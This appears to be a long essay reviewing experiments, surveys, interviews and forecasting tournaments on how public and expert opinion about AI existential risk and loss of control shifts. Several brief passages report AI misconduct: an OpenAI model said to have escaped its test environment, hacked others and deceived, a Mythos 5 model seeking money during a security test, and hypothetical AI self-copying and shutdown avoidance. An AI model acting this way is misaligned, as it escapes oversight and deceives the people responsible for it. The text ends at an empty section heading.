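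Social position can explain concern too. A safety researcher's income and friendships may depend on the problem being serious, just as an AI engineer's may depend on it being manageable. People also choose to join worried groups, as the Harvard audience did. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) suggests that believers in a technological "singularity" may have been overrepresented in the expert surveys that Nick Bostrom used to support his warnings about superintelligence.

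Stories and existing beliefs can also make people more likely to fear AI. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people judge events to be more common when examples come easily to mind. A well-told story about an AI takeover could have this effect as much as a news report. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that belief in the end of the world is surprisingly common in America and affects how people respond to global threats. People who already expect the world to end may readily accept AI as the cause.

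Some of these explanations fit either view too easily. PauseAI attributes dismissal to normalcy bias, the assumption that life will go on as usual. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* attributes fear of AI to status quo bias, the tendency to overvalue what one already has. Attachment to the way things are is thus supposed to make people both dismiss the risk and fear it. It explains very little unless someone can say in advance which effect it will have on whom.

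### When the cause of a belief matters

We can't tell whether a belief is true from what caused it, and the same applies to warnings about AI that are dismissed as marketing. Anyone can check an argument, regardless of who made it. Swoboda and colleagues accordingly say that it matters little or not at all who puts forward the popular objections to AI risk.

People's motives matter more when others can't check their verdict. It then matters whether they would have said the same thing if the truth were different. Suppose, as an invented example, that you think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and you ask an independent expert and an employee of the company that made it.

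| | Calls a safe system safe | Calls a dangerous system safe | Your estimate if they say "safe" | Your estimate if they say "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 90% | 30% | 8% | 64% |
| Company employee | 99% | 90% | 19% | 71% |

The employee's reassurance is almost no evidence of safety, because he would probably have given it either way. But discounting it only takes you back to about 20%, because his bias is no evidence that the system is dangerous. A warning from him would be stronger evidence than one from the expert, because he would hardly ever give one about a safe system. By the same reasoning, Bengio's change of mind deserves some extra weight because it undercut the value of his own life's work, while a warning from someone whose career depends on warnings deserves less weight.

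Yampolskiy compares sceptics of AI risk to people who deny climate change, and says the sceptics reject the scientific consensus of the AI safety community. But many people join that community because they already think the risk is serious, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had joined for other reasons.

A record of predictions is often more useful than guesses about motives. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Whatever worried them had not spoiled their judgement of near-term progress, though such progress is much easier to predict than whether AI will seize power.

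People can also disagree about a danger when neither side is biased. Bengio recalls that in 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed about how to treat the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi put at about 10%. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take every precaution. Fermi's caution is normal for a scientist deciding what to claim, and Szilard's is normal for someone deciding what to prepare for.

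## What reading or hearing the case changes

Researchers and campaigners have tested whether essays, news items and talks make people take the risk of losing control of AI more seriously. In most tests, people finished slightly more worried than they began. But many tests had no comparison group, and several of the people who ran them wanted the public to worry more.

### Alexander's essays

In the autumn of 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers to read an essay and rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. Each reader got one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their date of birth. Four made the case for concern, including one by Alexander. The fifth, on whether we live in a computer simulation, was a placebo. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern rose by half a point on average. The AI essays raised it significantly more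 than the placebo did, but none of the four was clearly more persuasive than the others.

Alexander questioned his readers again a month later and found that about two-thirds of the effect had lasted. Later experimenters have rarely, if ever, repeated this follow-up. According to a commenter, 3,627 people took the first survey and 2,347 the second, so about a third dropped out. This makes the two-thirds figure less certain, because readers who had found their essay convincing may have been more willing to come back. The dropout can't explain the initial rise, which Alexander measured on the day people read the essays.

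Another commenter suspected that some readers, who could tell whether their essay was about AI, gave a higher rating to please a writer they liked. Alexander had asked half of the readers for a rating only after they had read the essay, so that they would have no earlier answer to raise, and their ratings were about the same as the other half's. But readers who rated only once could also have rated higher out of politeness, so this doesn't rule that explanation out.

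His readers were also unusually familiar with the debate about AI risk. Only about 2% had never heard of it, and 60% knew it at least fairly well. Those who knew only a little raised their ratings by 0.8 points, which was not clearly different from the average.

### Short arguments, with and without replies

In 2024, AI Impacts tested much shorter texts on more ordinary members of the public. It polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment if humanity developed it. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the likelihood again. The question assumed that such AI would exist, so participants didn't have to give a low answer merely because they doubted it would be developed.

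The arguments changed people's estimates very little on average. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 20% of people in the main round raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer twice. The average rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. In a sample of 500, roughly 100 people would have raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen.

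In the first round, by contrast, 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimates and only seven raised them, though participants often said they found the argument fairly compelling. The organisers eventually noticed that they had printed counterarguments under each argument. When they removed these, estimates rose overall. They compared separate rounds rather than assigning people at random, but three people lowering their estimates for every one who raised them is hard to attribute to chance. A commenter suggested adding a response to each counterargument to see whether the direction would change again.

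The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons gave much lower initial estimates. The organisers think this was because two of the buttons, for under 1% and for 1 to 5%, made low answers look respectable.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It had the same introduction as the others, about how AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. People's ratings of an argument are evidently a poor guide to how it changed their beliefs.

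### News items and stories

Real journalism seems to have larger effects. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of existential risks, showed 500 American and Dutch participants a news article or video about AI as a threat to humanity. The group's *Paper Summary* reports that participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos worked better than articles. In April 2023 the group tested seven more items on 350 Americans. According to its *AI x-risk in the news*, average estimates rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

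Novelty may account for some of the difference from AI Impacts' results. In the first study, only about 7% of participants named AI among the most likely causes of extinction before they saw anything, so most had not thought of the idea themselves. But neither study included a comparison group that saw something unrelated, and participants who answer the same question just before and just after a frightening video can easily guess how the researchers expect their answers to change. A few people also accounted for much of the change, as the median rose much less than the mean for several items in the second study. The Observatory measured only the immediate effect, and cited other research in which about half of such effects lasted.

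The average estimate rose most after an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two items from Fox News raised concern least, and participants also trusted Fox less than the other outlets. But with 50 people per item, a ranking of outlets is not very reliable.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports a better-designed experiment, in which Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the danger, and one was a mixture. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Readers also found this article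 less credible, which weakened its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it most, apparently because its readers thought regulation would work, but its lead over the others was not statistically significant. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter added that each tone had only one article, so something other than tone could have made the difference.

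Stories about particular people may work better still. In a study led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a harm from AI, such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that every story increased concern, and that stories about an individual victim increased it more than versions built on statistics. The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was also the only invented one, as the rest drew on news reports. Campaigners would find it hard to apply this finding to loss of control, which has no victims yet.

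Experts may be harder to persuade than the public. The randomly assigned warnings in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had no clear effect on experts, while the headlines in the Zurich experiments led ordinary readers to think AI could do more.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at a public event at Harvard. He spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He then spent 35 minutes discussing objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who had collected them beforehand, and another 13 taking questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

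Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Taking the midpoint of each range, the average went from 50.5% to 56.9%. More than half of the audience, 61%, chose the same range both times, while 29 people went up and six went down. The answers depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject:

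| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Stayed | Went down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the evening sound far more persuasive than the average does. The median is the middle answer, here the 45th of 89 ranked from lowest to highest. People picked ranges, so the median could only be a midpoint, which was 50% for the range from 40% to 60% and 70% for the next range up. If 44 people had chosen something above 60% before the talk and 45 had afterwards, one person's changed answer would have raised the median by 20 points. The average counts everyone, including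 the 54 people who didn't change their answer. If those who went up and those who went down moved equally far, each moved by about 25 points, little more than one range.

The estimates are also conditional, not forecasts, because the question told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Anyone who expected governments to step in had to set that expectation aside. Soares's audience was self-selected, and 93% already agreed before he spoke that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard's own undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

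Newcomers may have moved most because they were hearing the arguments for the first time, while everyone else had already taken them into account. But if an hour of argument adds 12 points that last, the well-read should have arrived more worried than the newcomers, and they did not. Perhaps the effect fades, or further reading turns up objections as well as arguments. Or perhaps only newcomers who were already uneasy came to the talk. Nobody surveyed the audience again later, so the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

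The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares wonder whether these two were swayed by one of Kestin's questions, about whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing, but they admit that two people are weak evidence. They also concede that some of the audience may have felt pressure to report more worry after a talk urging it, even in an anonymous poll.

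Kestin put the other side's objections without necessarily holding them, but the audience at the Munk Debate in June 2023 heard from opponents who did hold them. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research posed an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell argued that it did not. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* records that 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark at the start. Global Nerdy reports that the sceptics had gained 4% of the vote by the end. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* points out that 92% had said they could change their minds, but most evidently did not. The closing vote also failed in the hall, and some people may never have emailed theirs in, so the small shift could mean nothing. Still, it is consistent with AI Impacts' accidental discovery that an argument shifts opinion little when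 people also see the replies to it.

### Famous names and real incidents

Pointing out that the people who build AI are afraid of it, as campaigners often do, seems to be one of their weaker arguments. Of the eleven arguments that AI Impacts tested, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. One commenter suggested this was because the text gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates. The average participant had started at 24%, so the experts may have come across as reassuring.

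In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they were responding. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

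For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to this account, an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The August groups accepted as plausible what the July groups had considered conjecture.

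Engagious gives no figures, and either of two changes to the script could have helped. The August version added the incident, but it also admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

Still, events do seem to be reaching people who never take part in a study. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans, without mentioning AI, to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI or something like it was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. In its latest survey, in 2026, the share was 34%. That is a rise of ten points in less than a year, compared with twelve points between April 2023 and December 2025. The Observatory attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and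 to that summer's incidents. It calls its method rough, and people who name a possible cause of extinction don't necessarily expect it to happen.

### Believing it and doing something about it

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in the early summer of 2026. In the poll, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, which is more than nine in ten of those who called it likely.

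Saying that voters "don't care" is probably too strong. A voter can be frightened of something but think no candidate would do anything about it, or use both places on the list for more immediate problems, such as this month's bills. People can also believe in a risk without worrying much about it. In Alexander's data, a commenter found four readers who gave the maximum rating to human-level AI arriving, to its turning hostile and to its defeating humanity, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. Another commenter suggested that these readers may have thought capable people were already working on the problem.

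To measure what would move people to act, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 18 messages about AI to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes, with three on each. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

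Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their data support a narrower claim, because the method ranks messages against one another, and one has to come last even if all 18 work. It doesn't show whether a message changed anyone's beliefs, and nobody in the study signed a petition or wrote to a representative. Three sentences are also a small sample of what one could say about extinction. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs but seldom saw it as a political matter; they thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling theme may therefore not produce the most action.

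People can also support action without accepting the argument for it. In Engagious's first round, participants backed six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. In Johanna's experiment, the hopeful article won at least as much support for regulation as the frightening one, although it raised perceived risk less. Which kind of article to write therefore depends on whether the goal is to pass a law or to help the public understand a danger.

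### Whether anyone tested the takeover scenario

Most of these studies presented AI risk as a single subject, mixing takeover, misuse and extinction. The table compares six of the studies.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result | Takeover kept separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 3,627 blog readers | Essay on another subject | Concern up 0.5 on a 10-point scale | Yes, in the questions |
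| AI Impacts | About 500 Americans | Argument about music | Estimate up 1.3 points | Partly, in the arguments |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 Americans and Dutch | None | Estimate up 6.8 points | No |
| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | Control group | "Extremely high" risk: 9%, against 2% | No, combined with misuse |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 89 people at a talk | None | Estimate up 6.4 points | No |
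| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Messages on five other themes | Existential risk ranked last | No |

In AI Impacts' polls, the arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a new and dangerous kind of agent ranked lower. This suggests that it is harder to persuade people of the risk of takeover, but each argument was tested on only about 45 people, so the order could easily change in another sample.

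Noah Wilson's pilot study is the only one here that tested a story of gradual loss of control. He gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, one of four readings, each about three minutes long, and asked how it had affected their concern. Overall, 79% said they were more concerned. The gradual story scored highest and an explanation of instrumental convergence and overly literal goals scored lowest, but the differences were not statistically significant. Wilson had no control group and did not ask people to rate their concern before the reading. He relied on their own reports of how they had changed, and AI Impacts' music argument gives some reason to distrust such reports.

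Alexander's experiment, the oldest, comes closest to separating the steps of the takeover argument. Besides asking about overall concern, he had participants rate how likely several claims were, from 1 to 10.

| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People will invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI will become superintelligent within a year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
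| A hostile superintelligence would defeat humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The third claim relates to motivation doubt and the fourth to vulnerability doubt, and both are conditional on the AI already existing. Before reading anything, Alexander's readers already found these two claims more plausible than the first two. Many of them apparently doubted that superintelligence would come soon but thought it would be dangerous if it did, like Ann in the invented example of two people at one percent.

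The essays stressed different steps but raised all four ratings by similar amounts. Alexander suggests that people who became more worried in general may have raised every answer to match. If so, the readers did not weigh the steps separately, and their ratings can't show which argument persuaded them. To find out, someone would have to give people an argument about only one step, such as why an AI might seek power, and see whether their answers about the other steps stayed the same.

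## What interviews and long debates change

Researchers have held interviews and weeks-long debates with people who doubt the danger from AI. Unlike an essay, both formats allow someone to answer a person's actual objections, and a long debate also leaves time to answer their replies. After the interviews, many people said they had changed their minds about something, but the long debates hardly changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

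### Ninety-seven conversations

Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS and ICML, two machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. *Interviews*, the project's website, has the main results and the transcripts that 83 of the researchers agreed to share.

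Gates asked the researchers about two arguments, and they were split on both. The first was that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off or limiting them, which is the part of instrumental convergence that matters most for control.

The objections covered all four kinds of doubt. Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that humanity would eventually build AGI, a vague term in the interviews. But 22% said it never would, most often because they could not see current progress leading to it. Of those who expected AGI, 32% thought it would take less than 50 years and 40% thought 50 to 200, so many did not expect to live to see it.

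Researchers often replied to both arguments with doubts about motivation. They said that designers would not choose an objective that caused such trouble, that normal AI development would solve the problem, or that alignment did not have to be perfect. Others doubted that people were vulnerable, because testing would catch faults before release, or because people or other AI systems would supervise the AI. The reply about testing is now less convincing, since Anthropic's checks before it released Mythos 5 did not reveal how severely the model would misbehave.

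Some researchers pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, and took this as a limit on how bad AI misalignment could be. That is reassuring only if the AI is no more powerful than the people it is being compared with. Seventeen researchers were more concerned about people misusing AI than about misalignment, and eleven thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. These categories are rough because one person sorted most of the answers and Gates did not check them all.

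### What the researchers said afterwards

Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates only added the question in later interviews and tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds. If everyone who wasn't asked would have said no, the share would fall to 25%.

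Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. Yet nobody in that 15% had expressed interest in working on alignment during the interview. People who said at the time that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect. This suggests that their first answer was more than momentary politeness, though they could have been polite both times. Neither the researchers' AGI forecasts nor their sympathy with the two arguments predicted whether the interview would have a lasting effect.

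Some researchers also seemed to change their views as they talked. Thirty said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it might. Four of the nine said more than 200 years, three said between 50 and 200, and two said less than 50. Four of the nine transcripts were checked, and in those the estimate came after the "never". Someone who goes from "never" to "in more than 200 years" concedes that AGI is possible, but that estimate gives no reason to worry about it this century.

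The interviews had no comparison group of researchers who talked with Gates about something else, so the changes can't all be attributed to the interviews. AI news during the spring and summer of 2022 may have changed some people's beliefs. The follow-up question also didn't distinguish between directions of change, so a researcher who became more convinced that the worry was silly could have reported a lasting effect.

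The interviewer probably also affected how persuasive the arguments were. Gates suggests in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that it helped to be noticeably friendly, know the arguments fairly well and have a Stanford position.

### A tournament and a two-month argument

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much harder test of persuasion, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in particular risks, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either group towards the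 other.

One explanation, which Scott Alexander later suggested, is that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not have been enough to absorb them. By then the Institute had run a smaller, more intensive study, in April and May 2023, that helps test this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results, some of which appeared earlier in Ezra Karger's figures. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree in advance on what evidence would move each side.

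Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned people took part. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

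Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive and questioned AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. They also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone became combative.

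Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%.

Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three credited the rapidly growing response to AI among governments and the public in the months after GPT-4 came out. One had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

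The participant who separated takeover from catastrophe was right to do so, because Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion or the population below one million. A permanent takeover by AI systems that left people alive and prosperous would not have counted. The 0.12% is therefore an estimate of extinction and near-extinction, and the sceptics may have thought loss of control much more likely.

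Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The notable exception was the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics left it out of their account of that group's case, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

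The choice of participants also made agreement unlikely. The organisers recruited sceptics who still gave very low estimates after months of discussion in the tournament. A study of undecided people might have found larger changes of opinion.

### What each side said would change its mind

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, each person estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The researchers used these answers to work out how high that person would put the risk if it didn't. The table gives each group's median for each number, calculated separately.

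| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Their risk if it happens / if not | Concerned: chance of event | Their risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Superforecasters become more worried | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Leading alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
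| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 23.8% |

The first event was the best candidate for bringing the groups together, but its effect would be small. In a typical pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, Blake was a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael was concerned and put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Blake's estimate would barely change and Yael's would rise to 30.5%, so they would disagree more. If evaluators had found nothing by 2030, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Both thought evaluators were more likely to find nothing, so on average the gap would shrink by only about one percentage point.

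The convergence would therefore come mostly from worried people relaxing after some uneventful years. The median sceptic would become ten times as worried if evaluators found the abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance. Mythos 5's search for money during a security test in 2026 somewhat resembles the second ability, but it falls far short of showing that AI can do all three in the real world.

The mathematics row is evidence against the hope that impressive results will win sceptics over. In 2023 the sceptics gave AI a higher chance of solving new mathematical problems than the concerned group did, and the median sceptic said it would make almost no difference to their estimate. By their own account, AI's later successes in mathematics should not have moved them much. Faster economic growth in the near term, another event that people often discuss, would not have changed the median person's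 estimate in either group.

Each group also trusted its own experts. News that alignment researchers had become less worried would cut the median concerned participant's estimate to 6%, but would leave the median sceptic's unchanged. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Participants probably assumed that if people whose judgement they trusted had changed their minds, something must have happened to justify it.

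People are not very reliable at predicting what will change their minds, though. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would have little effect on their estimates, yet policy was the main reason they gave for lowering them during the study. They also changed their answers when they had more time. With about ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that two deadly AI incidents, the second worse than the first, would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. In an exercise of about an hour, the median answer was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. Such incidents could reasonably raise someone's estimate, because they show how dangerous AI is, or lower it, because they would frighten governments into acting in time.

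### The next thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider range of disasters over a longer period. These disasters, caused by AI or, in some cases, by people misusing it, included extinction, a halving of the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below four out of ten. The table gives the median estimate of the chance that at least one would happen.

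| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than their total because each is the median of a separate set of answers.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) lists the sceptics' long-run concern among the study's thought-provoking conclusions. The sceptics mainly doubted that AI would kill everyone soon. They saw almost no chance of extinction by 2100, but the first row of the table shows that they gave about a one-in-thirteen chance of some AI disaster on this list by then. They put the chance of a large fall in well-being through misuse at 4%, compared with the concerned group's 2%.

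Some of them disliked the label for that reason, and their comments show that they took the subject seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance.

The sceptics' timetable could reflect doubt that humans are vulnerable, or only doubt that they will be vulnerable soon. Karger noted that both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100. The organisers also asked when AI would replace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and dominate people at least as much as people dominated other species at the time of the study. This is close to the second step of Carlsmith's argument, although it describes AI that has already taken over that role, peacefully or otherwise. The concerned group's median answer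 was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

So the typical sceptic expected people to remain in charge for roughly 350 years after AI had surpassed them at mental work. This looks like vulnerability doubt, and some of the sceptics' reasons fit. They thought AI would need robots or other physical abilities to gain power, and that societies might decide not to use it widely. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

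Some sceptics also thought AI's capabilities might be limited, because it could run out of useful training data or because the last few per cent of tasks might prove hard to master, as they have for self-driving cars. Some expected AI to remain a tool, or to share human values because people had trained it on human data. One sceptic, whom the report calls James, told a concerned participant that he would see the risk very differently if they were discussing the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He expected a delay at each of Carlsmith's three steps: it would take a long time to build superintelligence, more time for it to become misaligned, and then a long time for it to kill everyone.

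Most of the sceptics' long-run answers seem to express doubt about when AI would displace humans, more because they expect it to gain power slowly than because they expect its abilities to improve slowly. Only three of the eleven said AI would never displace humans. The other eight don't believe people will always stay in charge, so evidence that companies and governments were handing over power much faster than expected should worry them, even if AI's abilities developed exactly as they had predicted.

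The exact year, 2450, deserves little weight. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well that far ahead, and most research on forecasting skill covers forecasts of two years or less. Participants on both sides expressed similar doubts about their own numbers. A safer reading of the answer is "not for a very long time".

### Two ways to tell the same story

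Many of the disagreements turned out to be about how the world works more generally, not about AI. Sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that new technology takes longer to spread than its inventors expect. The concerned group started from the extinction of many other large mammals after humans arrived. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would soon be wiped out, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people could live safely beside something more intelligent than themselves.

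The video call transcripts show how little room this left for persuasion. Blake told Wesley, a concerned participant, that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". Wesley, who had the same facts as Blake, answered this sort of point by saying that events could unfold in many ways and that "very few of them leave humans alive".

A participant called Teshi noticed that the two groups were applying the same arithmetic to opposite outcomes. Sceptics listed the things that had to go wrong for humanity to die out, multiplied their probabilities, and got a small chance of extinction. The concerned group listed the things that had to go right for humanity to survive and got a small chance of survival. With five steps at 50% each, either method gives about 3%. The result depends mostly on which outcome is assumed to need a chain of events, and the arithmetic provides no basis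 for choosing.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued over who had the burden of proof. One suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting something unprecedented, while sceptics could simply point out that nothing like it had happened before. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He thought that if such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with a good record of prediction, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough.

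The forecasters' record gives this reply only limited support. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions settled by mid-2025. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters did so more. For example, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but it reached that standard in 2025. Expecting slow change serves them well on most subjects, but it had already misled them on AI. They could still be right about extinction, which depends on much more than the pace of progress.

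Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for why the tournament barely changed participants' views. If participants had been weighing evidence impartially, they should have learned something from each other. The results make more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely about distant events because they couldn't soon be proved wrong. Consistent with this, people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

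A more charitable possibility is that many participants had a reason to think the other side's way of reasoning fails on questions like this one, as their answers about whose experts to trust suggest. Two people who respect each other's judgement equally should move closer as soon as they learn that they disagree, but neither has to move if each has such a reason.

### Why the results differ

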